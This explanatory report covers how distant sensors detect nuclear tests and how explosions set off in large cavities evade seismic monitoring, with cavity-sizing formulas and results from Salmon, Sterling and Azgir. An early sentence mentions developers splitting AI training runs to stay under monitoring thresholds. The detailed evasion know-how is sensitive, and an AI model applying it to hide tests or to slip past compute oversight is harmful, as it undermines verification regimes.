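# Low-yield and cavity-decoupled nuclear tests: the limits of remote monitoring, and the comparison with split AI training

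## What the test ban forbids and how explosions are detected from afar

A nuclear test is an explosion that a state sets off to learn how a weapon design behaves. Its yield, the energy it releases, is expressed as the amount of TNT that would release the same energy, in tons for the smallest tests and thousands of tons (kilotons, or kt) for most. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kt. An explosion of that size in solid rock shakes the ground enough for seismometers on other continents to record it. An explosion of a few tons does not, and a state might also muffle a larger one by setting it off in a big underground cavity, which seismologists call decoupling. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (CTBT) forbids all of these tests. Negotiators, seismologists and weapons laboratories have argued since the late 1950s over which of them distant sensors can detect and identify. People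 who want limits on the training of large AI models now face a similar question, because a developer might split a training run among many sites to keep each below the size that a monitor looks for.

### From a partial ban to a ban on any yield

In 1958, American, British and Soviet negotiators began talks in Geneva on ending nuclear tests. They never settled how to police underground explosions, and the treaty their governments signed in August 1963 bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. It set up no international monitoring. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), the parties relied on the nuclear powers' national technical means, meaning each state's own satellites, air sampling and seismic stations.

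Testing continued underground. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep each underground weapons test at or below 150 kt, and in 1976 they extended the limit to single explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation. Explosions of that size could be detected without difficulty, but there was disagreement over how accurately the strength of a seismic signal could be converted into a yield, and therefore over whether the Soviet Union was keeping to the limit.

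A total ban forbids nuclear explosions of any size, but every monitoring network has a detection limit. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, states that for any network there will be some yield below which seismic methods cannot monitor with high confidence. It adds that a ban could still be in a state's interest if its benefits outweighed the significance of the violations that might go undetected. Verification is therefore partly a political judgement, but technical experts still have to establish how large a test can escape notice and what a tester could learn from it.

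The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body in which states negotiate arms treaties, worked on the CTBT until August 1996 but did not reach the consensus it requires. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. This was an unusual route for a disarmament treaty, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international physicians' movement against nuclear weapons. President Clinton signed the treaty two weeks after its adoption. The ban covers explosions for military or civilian purposes and has no minimum yield, but its lower limit is unclear. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a technical review for the US government, notes that the term "nuclear test explosion" lacks a clear definition. Nuclear powers still run subcritical experiments, in which the nuclear material never sustains a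 chain reaction, and the Council considers these lawful.

Thirty years on, 179 states have ratified the treaty, but it is still not in force. It takes effect only when 44 named states, all of them with nuclear weapons or some potential to make them, have ratified it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) counts nine that are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* explains that Russia did so to match the position of the United States, whose Senate had rejected the treaty in October 1999.

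Member states cannot request an on-site inspection, in which an international team searches the suspected place for physical evidence, until the treaty enters into force. Until then, any case against a suspected state has to rest on evidence from afar, unless that state invites visitors. Even after entry into force, a request would need 30 votes on the 51-member Executive Council. The team could search at most 1,000 square kilometres, for 60 days with a possible extension of 70, and the host state could restrict access to sites covering up to 50 square kilometres. Within those limits, the National Research Council expected an unhindered team, sent to a well-located event, to find evidence of any nuclear explosion above about 0.1 kt. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, has held inspection exercises in Kazakhstan and Jordan and scheduled another, with about 250 experts, in Namibia for October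 and November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026).

### Four kinds of sensor

The treaty prescribes an International Monitoring System (IMS) of 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The CTBTO runs the network, and more than 90 percent of the 337 facilities are already in service.

Eleven hydroacoustic stations monitor the oceans. Six use underwater microphones in a deep layer of the sea that carries sound over very long distances, and five are seismic stations on islands, which detect the ground motion the sound causes when it reaches land. An underwater explosion produces a recognisable repeating pulse as its gas bubble swells and shrinks on the way up. Sixty infrasound stations record pressure waves in the air at frequencies too low for human hearing. They mainly detect explosions in the atmosphere, though ground heaving above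 an underground explosion also produces infrasound.

The 80 radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and the plan is for 40 of them to measure radioactive xenon as well. Xenon is a noble gas that hardly reacts with anything, so it can seep out through cracks in rock even when the particles stay trapped. Analysts run weather models backwards to work out where the air came from. Radionuclide monitoring is the only one of the four IMS methods that can show that an explosion was nuclear, because a chemical explosion produces no fission products.

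The seismic network is the largest, with 50 primary stations that send data to Vienna continuously and 120 auxiliary stations that send it on request. Many primary stations are arrays of 5 to 30 instruments spread over several square kilometres. Comparing when a wave reaches each instrument gives the direction of the source, and combining the records reveals signals that would be lost in the noise of a single instrument's record.

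Detecting underground tests depends mostly on seismology, because rock suppresses the other signals. Satellites detect no flash, microphones in the sea may record nothing, and a well-sealed shaft may keep the radioactive debris in. The National Research Council quotes a calculation that gives the xenon network an average 88 percent chance of detecting a 1 kt underground test within 14 days, but it assumes that a tenth of the xenon escapes promptly, which does not always happen. After North Korea's test of October 2006, which the US government put below 1 kt, an IMS station in northern Canada picked up xenon about two weeks later. After the larger test of May 2009, nobody reported any radioactive trace, although 61 seismic stations recorded the event.

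Seismic waves are harder to contain. Between about 2,500 and 9,000 kilometres from the source, waves that have passed through the Earth's deep interior lose little strength, so stations outside a large country can monitor its whole territory. Signals at these distances are called teleseismic. Regional signals, recorded within about 1,600 kilometres, are stronger and are often the only usable ones for explosions below 1 kt. However, they travel through the crust and uppermost mantle, the most varied part of the Earth, which distorts them, so analysts have to calibrate each region before trusting them.

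### Detection, location and identification

A good station records tens or even hundreds of signals a day, most of no interest. Deciding whether any of them came from a nuclear test takes several steps, and a test can be missed at any step.

Detection means recognising that an event took place. Analysts first sort the signals from many stations into groups that share one source. A network usually counts as detecting events of a given size if there is a 90 percent chance that at least three stations record them. The smallest event that meets this criterion is the network's detection threshold. Three stations are enough to estimate the event's position.

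To locate an event, a computer searches for the place and time of origin that best fit the waves' arrival times at each station. Timing errors and imperfect knowledge of wave speeds make the location uncertain, so it is given as an ellipse. For small events in well-calibrated regions, the ellipse can be 1,000 square kilometres or less, which is the largest area that the treaty would open to inspectors. An event that is clearly more than about 10 kilometres deep is unlikely to be an explosion.

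Seismologists identify an event as an explosion, an earthquake or something else, such as a mine collapse, from how its source moves the rock. An explosion pushes the rock outward in every direction, which produces strong P waves. These waves arrive first and compress and stretch the rock along their line of travel. In an earthquake, one block of rock slides past another. This motion is good at producing S waves, which shake the rock sideways, and surface waves, which travel along the top of the Earth. At long range, seismologists compare the body-wave magnitude (mb), a measure of size taken here from P waves, with the surface-wave magnitude (Ms). Of two shallow events with the same mb, the earthquake will normally have the larger Ms.

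This comparison is less reliable for small events, because their surface waves are hard to distinguish from background noise. It can also fail for larger ones. The CTBTO's data centre uses the ratio to screen out events that look like earthquakes, and according to the National Research Council, it came close to discarding North Korea's 2006 and 2009 tests this way. The organisation adopted new screening rules in 2010.

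The better method for small events compares P and S waves at high frequencies on regional records, and one or two nearby stations may be enough for it. After the Soviet Union broke up and its archives of regional signals from Central Asia opened, seismologists found in them 26 nuclear explosions at the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan, most of them below 1 kt, that distant stations had not revealed. The method works less well in tectonically active areas such as parts of the Middle East, where the ground can weaken S waves more than P waves. The smallest event that analysts can identify there is larger than the smallest they can detect, and the Council said in 2012 that the difference still needed proper measurement.

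Small tests are harder to identify because natural seismic events become about ten times as common with each unit decrease in magnitude, from some 21 a day worldwide above mb 4 to some 210 above mb 3. Comparing wave types distinguishes explosions from earthquakes, but not nuclear explosions from chemical ones. Mining companies set off several million tons of chemical explosive a year, so a tester might try mine masking, which means hiding a test's signal in that of a mining blast. The CTBTO supplies data and technical advice, but the treaty leaves identification to the member states, some of which have secret sources of information.

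### Magnitude and yield

Magnitude is logarithmic. One unit of mb is a factor of ten in the amplitude of the ground motion, and 0.3 units is a factor of two. To turn a magnitude into a yield, seismologists use a formula that they have fitted to past explosions of known size:

mb = A + B log Y

Here Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base ten. The constant A depends on how well the ground transmits P waves. It is 4.45 for Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and other places with old, stable rock, which transmits P waves well, and 4.05 for Nevada, where they fade faster, so the same explosion looks smaller in Nevada. Iran and much of Turkey resemble Nevada in this respect. The formula holds only for coupled explosions, those in close contact with the surrounding rock.

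For tests above about 1 kt, the National Research Council uses a slope, B, of 0.75, taken from work that the seismologist John Murphy published in 1996. The slope is less than 1 because testers buried larger devices deeper to keep the debris in, and deeper burial weakens the waves for each ton of yield. Explosions of different yields at the same depth follow a slope of 1.0. A tester with a very small device would probably bury it deeper than the 0.75 rule implies, since gas might escape from the shallower depth. For magnitudes below 4, the Council therefore uses a slope of 1.0 with the same two constants.

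The choice makes little difference near 1 kt, where the two lines meet, but matters increasingly at lower yields. The yields here are in tons and come from the formulas.

| mb | Stable rock, slope 0.75 | Stable rock, slope 1.0 | Nevada-type rock, slope 0.75 | Nevada-type rock, slope 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 180 | 280 | 630 | 710 |
| 3.8 | 140 | 220 | 460 | 560 |
| 3.4 | 40 | 89 | 140 | 220 |
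| 2.8 | 6 | 22 | 22 | 56 |

Suppose a state sets off a 100-ton nuclear explosion in stable rock, and the monitoring network reliably records events of mb 3.6 and above. With a slope of 0.75, the explosion has a magnitude of mb 3.7 and the network detects it, but with a slope of 1.0 the magnitude is only 3.45 and the explosion may well go unrecorded. At 10 tons the two predictions differ by half a magnitude unit, or about a factor of three in amplitude.

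The Council calls its slope of 1.0 conservative, and it is in the sense that it gives a larger yield for a given magnitude, and so a higher detection threshold for the network. But the 2012 report does not use this slope throughout. Its main table of detectable yields follows the 1.0 formulas exactly, while a footnote elsewhere equates mb 3.8 with 135 to 250 tons and mb 2.8 with 6 to 25 tons, "depending on geology". The lower figure in each pair is what the 0.75 formula gives for stable rock, and the upper one is close to what the 1.0 formula gives for the same rock. Most of the spread therefore seems to come from the slope, and the table's own figure for Nevada-type rock at mb 3.8, 560 tons, lies well outside it. The estimate also jumps where the Council changes formulas, going from about 250 tons to about 350 at mb 4.0 in stable rock with no change in the signal. A yield threshold for small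 tests means little unless the slope is given, because two published figures may differ by a factor of two or three even when their sources agree on what the instruments can record.

Decoupling adds a larger error of the same kind. If a cavity reduced the amplitude of the seismic waves tenfold, the magnitude would fall by a full unit. An analyst who assumed the explosion was coupled would then underestimate its yield by a factor of ten if the magnitude-yield slope were 1.0, or by a factor of more than twenty if it were 0.75. In 2002 the Academy's panel considered such evasion methods and judged that a tester could not confidently hide an explosion of more than 1 or 2 kt. The National Research Council returned to this finding ten years later.

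## Theory: why an explosion in a large cavity shakes the ground less

The idea of decoupling came from Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation. He set it out in March 1959 with three colleagues, R. E. LeLevier, E. A. Martinelli and W. G. McMillan, in a RAND report, *A Method of Concealing Underground Nuclear Explosions*. They calculated how strongly a 1.7 kt explosion in a hole in salt would shake the ground. The signal measured from Rainier, an American test of the same yield in Nevada tuff, a soft volcanic rock, was about 300 times larger. On that estimate, a decoupled 100 kt test could shake the ground as little as an ordinary test of a third of a kiloton. Latter (1960), in *Concealment of Underground Explosions*, claimed that the control system then under discussion in Geneva would not detect such a test.

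### The proposal reaches Geneva

A conference of experts had designed that control system, a worldwide network of seismic stations, in 1958, and American scientists assumed that it could detect explosions of 5 kt and above. In March 1959 a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee examined Latter's method. *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*, by the panel's chairman, Lloyd Berkner, passed on a theoretical estimate that a cavity in hard rock could reduce the signal by a factor of about 700, which would make a 3.5-megaton explosion look like one of 5 kt. The panel, whose members included Latter and the physicist Hans Bethe, doubted that anyone could afford so large a hole. It formally concluded that a tester could reduce the signal "by a factor of ten or more". It had some evidence for ten, because one Nevada test in 1958 had produced a signal a tenth the size of that from another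 test of roughly equal yield, although nobody had tried to muffle it.

By the summer, the lower figure was affecting policy. George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, told officials that a recent pessimistic briefing on the control system had assumed that decoupling by a factor of ten would work and that on-site inspections would rarely succeed. He thought the picture was much the same as in 1958 without those assumptions, according to the *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. His predecessor, James Killian, wrote in *Memorandum From Killian to Kistiakowsky* that he wanted the United States to tell the Soviet side everything about what he called the "Latter Hole" and to propose experiments to test it. He argued that these had to include nuclear explosions because nothing else would show convincingly whether the theory was right.

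Scientists from the three governments met in Geneva in late November 1959 to discuss how to detect underground tests. *The Failure at Geneva* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1960) reported that the talks ended in deadlock. In *Telegram From Harold Brown to McCone*, Brown complained to the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission that the Soviet experts accepted the very large decoupling factor in private but denied it in the formal sessions. This is one side's account of a bad-tempered meeting, and Brown was arguing for resuming low-yield tests. He urged a ban only on underground explosions above 100 or 150 kt, partly because a cavity for anything much larger would be slow and expensive to make.

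The *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group* found it very hard to estimate the control system's capability below about 20 kt, even without considering explosions in large holes. Decoupling remained a problem after seismometers had improved. By 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that seismic networks could detect and identify explosions below 1 kt if nobody tried to hide them. But a monitor could not claim that capability, because it also had to allow for any credible method of evasion.

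### What happens to the energy

In a coupled explosion, the surrounding rock takes up most of the energy. The rock nearest the device melts, and a shock wave crushes and deforms the rock further out. The shock weakens as it spreads, and beyond some distance the rock is elastic, meaning it springs back after the wave passes without permanent damage. A distant seismometer records only what crosses into this elastic region, so the explosion acts as a source the size of the whole damaged zone. In the Rainier test, the rock 110 metres from the device moved outward by 15 cm.

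This picture also explains why a test's long-range signal is roughly proportional to the energy released. Latter, Martinelli and Teller (1959), in *A seismic scaling law for underground explosions*, derived this relation by assuming that the damaged zone is similar for all explosions and that the rock beyond it transmits only low-frequency waves. The result matched observations.

In a large cavity, the explosion's energy heats the gas before reaching the rock. The gas pressure rises by as much as 100 atmospheres and pushes on the wall over a wide area. If the pressure is low enough, the wall moves outward slightly without cracking or flowing, so there is no damaged zone and the seismic source is only as large as the cavity.

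A blast wave in the gas could still strike the wall harder than the steady pressure that follows. Berkner's panel therefore suggested filling the cavity with a light gas such as hydrogen, or pumping out most of the air, so that the energy would reach the wall as radiation. The radiation would heat the wall, to above 100,000°C in one of the panel's examples. Material would boil off the wall, and the recoil would add to the seismic signal. The panel thought this effect was probably small, and suggested hanging thin foils in the cavity to absorb some of the heat if it proved larger.

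Once the shock has died away, the gas presses evenly on the wall with a pressure of

P = (γ − 1) W / V

Here W is the energy released, V is the cavity's volume, and γ is a property of the gas that determines how much of its heat appears as pressure. As long as the wall stays elastic, the strength of the low-frequency waves depends on P multiplied by V, which by the formula equals (γ − 1) W and so does not depend on the volume. Doubling the volume of a cavity that is already big enough to keep the wall elastic halves the pressure, but the pressure acts on a larger cavity, so the signal stays the same. The panel found this limit on muffling in 1959, and it is the reason for the term "fully decoupled". The remaining signal still grows in proportion to the yield.

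The panel said it had not worked out the effect on long-period surface waves and did not know how often cracks occur in rock. If gas pressure opened cracks in the wall, the cavity would expand much more than an unbroken one and produce a larger signal. The panel itself found it odd that the predicted shock was about 30 times weaker than the ground shock observers had measured from open-air explosions of the same yield.

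### How large the cavity must be

Most rock withstands squeezing well but breaks easily when something pulls it apart. The weight of the rock above a deep cavity squeezes the wall, while gas pressure inside stretches it. Latter's limit on the gas pressure, known as the Latter criterion, aims to keep the wall under compression during and shortly after the explosion:

P ≤ ½ ρ g h

In this expression ρ is the average density of the rock, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the depth. The product ρgh is the overburden pressure, meaning the weight of the overlying rock on each unit of area, so the gas may press on the wall with no more than half of it. Combining the criterion with the formula for gas pressure gives the smallest suitable volume:

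V = 2 (γ − 1) W / (ρ g h)

The cavity volume required for decoupling is proportional to the yield and shrinks with depth. The radius grows as the cube root of the yield, so at a given depth an explosion with eight times the yield needs a cavity twice as wide.

The panel put the overburden pressure at about one atmosphere for every 5 metres of depth, or 200 atmospheres at 1 km, so the criterion allows 100. The panel had calculated that 1 kt needs 150,000 cubic metres if the pressure must stay at 50 atmospheres, and at 100 atmospheres the volume halves to 75,000. This is close to the 70,000 cubic metres per kiloton that Latter stipulated for salt at about that depth, which for 1 kt is a sphere with a radius of about 26 metres. Latter, Martinelli and colleagues (1960) called Latter's figure the Geneva specification in *The effect of plasticity on decoupling of underground explosions*. They calculated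 that in a cavity of this size the permanent flow of the rock does not contribute to the muffling, even at depths where some rock flows during construction.

A 100 kt explosion would need a spherical cavity about 240 metres across to meet the specification. Latter wrote that construction engineers considered this feasible. The National Research Council disagreed. In 2012 it rejected the common claim that a 70 kt test could be made to look like a 1 kt test, because nobody could fully decouple a 70 kt explosion.

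The cavity sizes that the Council gives for salt follow the cube-root rule only loosely. The volumes below come from its radii and diameters.

| Yield | Radius | Volume | Volume per kiloton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 kt (the American shot of 1966) | 16.7 m | 19,500 m³ | 51,000 m³ |
| 1 kt | about 25 m | 65,000 m³ | 65,000 m³ |
| 5 kt | about 36.5 m (diameter 73 m) | 204,000 m³ | 41,000 m³ |

If a radius of 16.7 metres is right for 0.38 kt, then 1 kt needs a radius of about 23 metres and 5 kt needs a diameter of 79 metres. Starting from a radius of 25 metres for 1 kt gives a diameter of 85 metres for 5 kt. Depth does not explain the mismatch, because the 1 kt figure is for the deepest of the three cavities, at 1 km, which should have the smallest volume per kiloton but has the largest.

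Part of the spread probably comes from different ideas of how large a cavity must be for full decoupling. The 1966 explosion exceeded the Latter criterion by a factor of 1.8, so its gas pressure reached about 0.9 times the overburden pressure. But M. D. Denny and D. M. Goodman, who reanalysed the data in 1990, found it nearly fully decoupled and concluded that a larger cavity would not have raised the decoupling factor above about 70. Meeting the criterion would have required a cavity 1.8 times as large for little gain. Berkner's panel had guessed in 1959 that a cavity could bear the full overburden pressure, and for this one explosion in salt, that guess was closer than Latter's stricter rule.

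A shallower cavity has to be larger to muffle an explosion by the same amount. Murphy, Kitov and colleagues (1996), in *Further Studies of the Seismic Characteristics of Russian Explosions in Cavities*, calculated that a 1 kt explosion at a depth of 290 metres in limestone would need a cavity with a radius of about 32 metres to match the muffling of the 1966 shot.

According to the Council, the decoupling factor for salt falls steeply as the gas pressure rises from one to two times the overburden pressure. Seismologists call an explosion "overdriven" when it is too powerful for its cavity in this way. A designer testing a new device may not know its yield to within a factor of two, and underestimating it by that much would lose most of the muffling.

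### Why muffling weakens at high frequency

A decoupling factor of 70 applies to low-frequency vibrations. Every explosion sends out waves of many frequencies, whose strength is roughly constant up to the corner frequency and falls above it. The larger the source, the lower its corner frequency, because waves shorter than the source partly cancel one another. A coupled explosion acts as a source the size of its damaged zone. A decoupling cavity is much smaller than the damaged zone that the same yield would produce if coupled, so its corner frequency is higher.

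John Murphy and B. W. Barker calculated in 1995 how the difference between coupled and decoupled signals varies with frequency for a yield of 10 kt, and the Council reproduces their curves. The corner frequency is 2 cycles per second (Hz) for the coupled explosion and 12.5 Hz for the fully decoupled one. Below 2 Hz, the coupled signal is about 70 times larger. Between 2 and 12.5 Hz, the gap narrows because the coupled signal is falling while the decoupled signal is still nearly level, and near 10 Hz the ratio is about 15. For 1 kt, the ratio falls at higher frequencies, to 30 at about 15 Hz and 10 at about 25 Hz.

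In 1959, Berkner's panel already gave the characteristic frequency of a cavity as the speed of sound in the rock divided by the cavity's radius. Converted from radians to cycles per second, the panel's values of 5 km per second and 33 metres give 24 Hz, close to the 25 Hz that Denny and Goodman obtained for 1 kt by scaling up the 1966 shot. The panel also reduced its decoupling factor from 700 to 350 for a 1 kt explosion recorded at about 10 Hz.

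A cavity muffles an explosion less at high frequencies than at low ones. This mattered little in 1959, because the stations of the Geneva system would have been more than 2,000 km from most explosions, where they could easily receive only frequencies below 1 Hz. A station within several hundred kilometres can often record up to 20 Hz if the rock transmits waves well, as it does in most of Russia and all of North Korea. At such a station, the signal from a decoupled explosion is larger relative to that from a coupled one than it is at a distant station. This advantage is smaller for low yields, because the frequencies at which the muffling weakens rise as the yield falls, and rock absorbs high frequencies fastest.

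### How the predictions have fared

Chemical explosions in a Louisiana salt mine first tested the theory in 1959. Allen and Adams (1961), in *Seismic Decoupling for Explosions in Spherical Underground Cavities*, reported that Latter's theory had predicted a decoupling factor of 130. Latter reported a measured factor of about 120, and the Livermore laboratory's *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* gave 100. These figures are compatible with Latter's original 300, because that figure compared a cavity in salt with a coupled explosion in tuff, while the Louisiana shots were all in salt. Latter attributed the remaining factor of two or three to the difference in rock. A quoted decoupling factor is therefore ambiguous unless its author names the rock around the coupled explosion.

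Nuclear explosions were harder to predict. The observed factors below for 1966 and 1976 come from the Council.

| Explosion | Calculated factor | Observed factor |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, in salt, 1959 | 130 | 100 to 120 |
| Nuclear, 0.38 kt, in salt, 1966 (American) | about 125 | 72 |
| Nuclear, 8 to 10 kt, in salt, 1976 (Soviet) | 50 to 65 | 12 to 15 |

The first prediction of a nuclear test's decoupling factor was too high by a factor of 1.7, or about a quarter of a magnitude unit. The second was three to five times too high, even though the modellers had already adjusted their codes to reproduce the factor of 72 from 1966. The Soviet cavity was about the size that the Council considers right for 5 kt, so the explosion was overdriven. Scaling from the 1966 shot puts its gas pressure at roughly one and a half to two times the overburden pressure. The adjusted codes showed only a modest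 loss of muffling at that pressure, but the actual loss was much larger.

The observed value for 1976 also depends on a calculation. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, compared the shot's magnitude with that of the larger coupled explosion that had created the cavity. Both were at the same depth, so a magnitude-yield slope of 1.0 is appropriate. A slope of 0.75 would raise the decoupling factor to between 20 and 25, still less than half the lowest prediction. Sykes used stations between 785 and 2,760 km away. Measurements from within 110 km are much more scattered, but they also fall well below the predicted values.

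The 1976 shot also contradicts Latter's conclusion from the chemical explosions that an overloaded cavity can still muffle a blast well. He and his colleagues had at first suspected that decoupling would vanish as soon as the wall stopped behaving elastically. But in Louisiana, a charge that exceeded the elastic limit by a factor of about 15 still had its signal reduced by a factor of 30. Latter inferred that a tester could set off 20 kt in a cavity meant for 1 or 2 kt and still escape detection by the Geneva system. He also thought a nuclear explosion would do at least as well as a chemical one, because its initial burst of pressure on the wall is over before the cavity has time to respond. But the Soviet cavity lost most of its muffling at only about twice the proper yield, so chemical shots are a poor guide to overloaded nuclear ones, at least in salt.

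The Council attributes the errors mainly to how modellers estimated the strength of the salt. They used values from laboratory samples or from undisturbed salt, but a larger nuclear explosion had already shocked the salt around each cavity. Different assumptions about the salt's strength give different decoupling factors for the same cavity. The theory also treats the cavity wall as elastic, which is an idealisation even in the best case on record. Denny and Goodman found that the 1966 explosion, which counts as almost fully decoupled, disturbed the salt out to about 80 metres, nearly five times the cavity's radius.

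Murphy accepted that his calculations, which were among those that did not match the 1976 result, did not fit overdriven explosions. He and his colleagues had already written in 1996 that their models depended strongly on how rock responds at low pressures, which laboratories had not determined, and that there were too few experiments to settle the matter. They still regarded cavity decoupling as the greatest challenge to seismic monitoring of a test ban. They thought the 1966 shot had established that the method works, and that the open question was how much muffling a tester would lose by using a smaller or elongated cavity, which is easier to make than a large sphere.

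In Soviet chemical tests in limestone, the cavity's shape did not affect how much low frequencies were muffled, even when the cavity was six or more times longer than it was wide. Simulations had predicted this. The charges were 6 tons at most, so the result provides little evidence of how fractured rock would behave around a nuclear explosion.

Murphy's later work suggested that evasion in hard rock would require a larger cavity than previously thought. Earlier estimates put the radius needed for 1 kt at about 20 metres, but in 2009 he concluded that it was nearly the same as in salt, about 25 metres. That increase roughly doubles the volume to excavate.

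Murphy and the Council therefore disagree less than it first appears, since both accept a factor of about 70 for a small explosion in a large enough salt cavity. The Council reads the failed predictions as a warning to the tester, who would have to assume much less muffling than the codes predict or give up the attempt. That argument is strong for undersized cavities but weaker for a tester who digs one of ample size, because the 1976 explosion was overdriven and is not evidence of how a properly sized cavity would perform at several kilotons.

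The Council expects calculations for hard rock to be less reliable than those for salt. Most of the codes treat rock as a continuous solid, but real granite contains joints and faults along which whole blocks can shift. The only measured decoupling factors the Council cites for hard rock, about 20 to 40, come from chemical explosions of about 10 tons or less.

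## Field experiments: explosions set off in cavities from 1959 to 2026

The most direct way to measure a decoupling factor is to set off two explosions in the same rock at the same depth, one in a cavity and one coupled, and record both with the same instruments. If their yields differ, seismologists have to scale one to the other, and the result depends partly on the scaling rule. Few of the experiments since 1959 meet all these conditions. Some had no coupled explosion for comparison, and only two nuclear explosions in cavities have given a usable factor, both in salt.

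### Salt: Cowboy, Salmon and Sterling

Project Cowboy was a series of American chemical explosions in a Louisiana salt mine in 1959. The experimenters fired charges in spherical cavities and compared them with coupled charges in the same salt. Early reports gave decoupling factors of 100 to 120. Murphy and colleagues later put the factor for the fully decoupled shots at about 70, citing an analysis Murphy published in 1980. The difference is about 0.2 magnitude units, and it shows that a decoupling factor depends partly on how an analyst interprets the records.

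Killian called for nuclear experiments in 1959, but the United States did not try one in a large cavity until 1966. It made the cavity with Salmon, a coupled explosion of 5.3 kt on 22 October 1964, about 820 metres down in a salt dome in Mississippi. Salt is one of the few rocks in which the hole left by a nuclear explosion usually stays open for months or years. Salmon left one with a radius of 16.7 metres.

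On 3 December 1966, engineers hung a 0.38 kt device called Sterling in the middle of the cavity left by Salmon and fired it. Salmon served as the coupled explosion for comparison, although its yield was 14 times larger. The National Research Council's *Dealing with Evasive Underground Nuclear Testing* (2012), an appendix to its technical review of the treaty, gives the decoupling factor as 72 ± 8. At low frequencies, the 380-ton explosion therefore shook the ground about as much as a coupled explosion of 5.3 tons. The figure of about 70 in nearly every later discussion of evasion comes from this one test.

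### Azgir: a larger explosion and a water-filled cavity

The Soviet Union repeated the two-step method on a larger scale at Azgir, a test site among the salt domes north of the Caspian Sea, in what is now Kazakhstan. In 1971 it set off a coupled explosion of 64 kt at a depth of nearly 1,000 metres, which had a magnitude of mb 6.06 and left a cavity with a mean diameter of 74 metres. In 1976 Soviet engineers fired a device of 8 to 10 kt inside the cavity. That explosion had a magnitude of 4.06 and was recorded by many stations in Europe and Asia and some as far away as Canada. According to news reports at the time, analysts promptly identified it as a decoupled nuclear test.

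Scaling down from the 64 kt shot gives the magnitude that a coupled explosion of 8 or 10 kt would have had in the same place. For a yield of 8 kt and a magnitude-yield slope of 1.0, that is 6.06 + log(8/64), or 5.16. The observed magnitude was 4.06, or 1.10 units lower. The decoupling factor is the amplitude ratio that corresponds to this difference, which is ten to the power of 1.10, or about 12.

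| Yield of the 1976 shot | Slope | Expected coupled mb | Shortfall | Decoupling factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kt | 1.0 | 5.16 | 1.10 | 12 |
| 10 kt | 1.0 | 5.25 | 1.19 | 16 |
| 8 kt | 0.75 | 5.38 | 1.32 | 21 |
| 10 kt | 0.75 | 5.46 | 1.40 | 25 |

The slope of 1.0 is the better choice because the two explosions were at the same depth. The magnitudes also carry some error, and a mistake of 0.1 in either one would change the factor by about a quarter. None of these adjustments brings the factor near 70. The National Research Council calculates that a 10 kt explosion there would have had a magnitude of about 3.4 if the 1976 shot had been fully decoupled. The actual shot had more than four times the amplitude of a magnitude 3.4 explosion.

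The cavity was too small to fully decouple the explosion. The Council's rule of thumb for salt is that making a cavity big enough for full decoupling takes a coupled explosion 14 to 20 times larger than the one to be decoupled. By that rule, the 64 kt explosion had made a cavity big enough for 3 to 5 kt, and the engineers set off two or three times that yield in it.

In July 1968 a 27 kt explosion at a depth of 597 metres created a second cavity at Azgir, with a volume of about 101,000 cubic metres. Groundwater then flooded it through the shaft used to lower the device. Between April 1975 and January 1979 the Soviet Union set off six more nuclear explosions in the flooded cavity, with yields from 0.01 to 0.5 kt, mainly to make elements heavier than plutonium. Murphy and his Russian co-authors calculated that if the cavity had been filled with air, it would have muffled a 1.3 kt explosion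 as well as the Mississippi cavity muffled Sterling. All six shots would then have been fully decoupled, and distant stations would not have detected them.

Distant stations recorded the two largest, of 0.35 and 0.5 kt, at magnitudes between 4.0 and 4.5. A coupled 1 kt explosion at Azgir has a magnitude of 4.5 at most. Scaling down from that by one magnitude unit per tenfold drop in yield gives no more than 4.0 and 4.2 for coupled explosions of these two yields, so the water had not muffled them. In records from within 8 km, the shots of 0.08 and 0.1 kt looked roughly like coupled explosions of the same yield, and the 0.35 kt shot was stronger than a coupled one at low frequencies. The smallest, of 10 tons, produced waves at least five times stronger than expected in a narrow band around 10 Hz.

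The same group explained the peak with computer simulations. The explosion boils the water around it, and the bubble of steam expands until a shock wave reflected from the cavity wall stops its growth. In the 10-ton case, the bubble reached a radius of about 6 metres, shrank to under 4 and began to expand again, in a cycle of about 80 milliseconds. That corresponds to 12 Hz, close to the observed 10 Hz. Because the water governed the signal, the six shots added little to what seismologists know about salt. But they established that a flooded cavity does not hide an explosion, which matters because the cheapest way to make a large hole in salt is to dissolve it out with water.

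### Chemical explosions in limestone and other hard rock

Evidence for rocks other than salt comes almost entirely from chemical explosions. Soviet scientists carried out the largest systematic set in the summer of 1960, in limestone at a uranium mine in Kirghizia (now Kyrgyzstan). Western researchers got access to the data only in the 1990s. *Seismic characteristics of cavity decoupled explosions in limestone* (Kitov, Murphy and colleagues, 1997) describes 22 explosions of 0.1, 1 and 6 tons, 10 of them coupled and 12 in cavities. Miners had dug five chambers off a tunnel about 290 metres below the surface. Three were spheres with radii of 1.81, 2.88 and 4.92 metres, and two were elongated. Instruments in the mine recorded the explosions at distances from 10 to 250 metres.

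The peak ground motion from a coupled 1-ton charge was about ten times that from the same charge in the 2.88-metre sphere. This ratio understates the decoupling factor because the coupled shot has a lower corner frequency, so the two peaks come from different parts of the spectrum. Murphy and his co-authors therefore compared the full waveforms frequency by frequency. The decoupling factor was greatest, at about 25, near 75 Hz, the corner frequency of the coupled shot.

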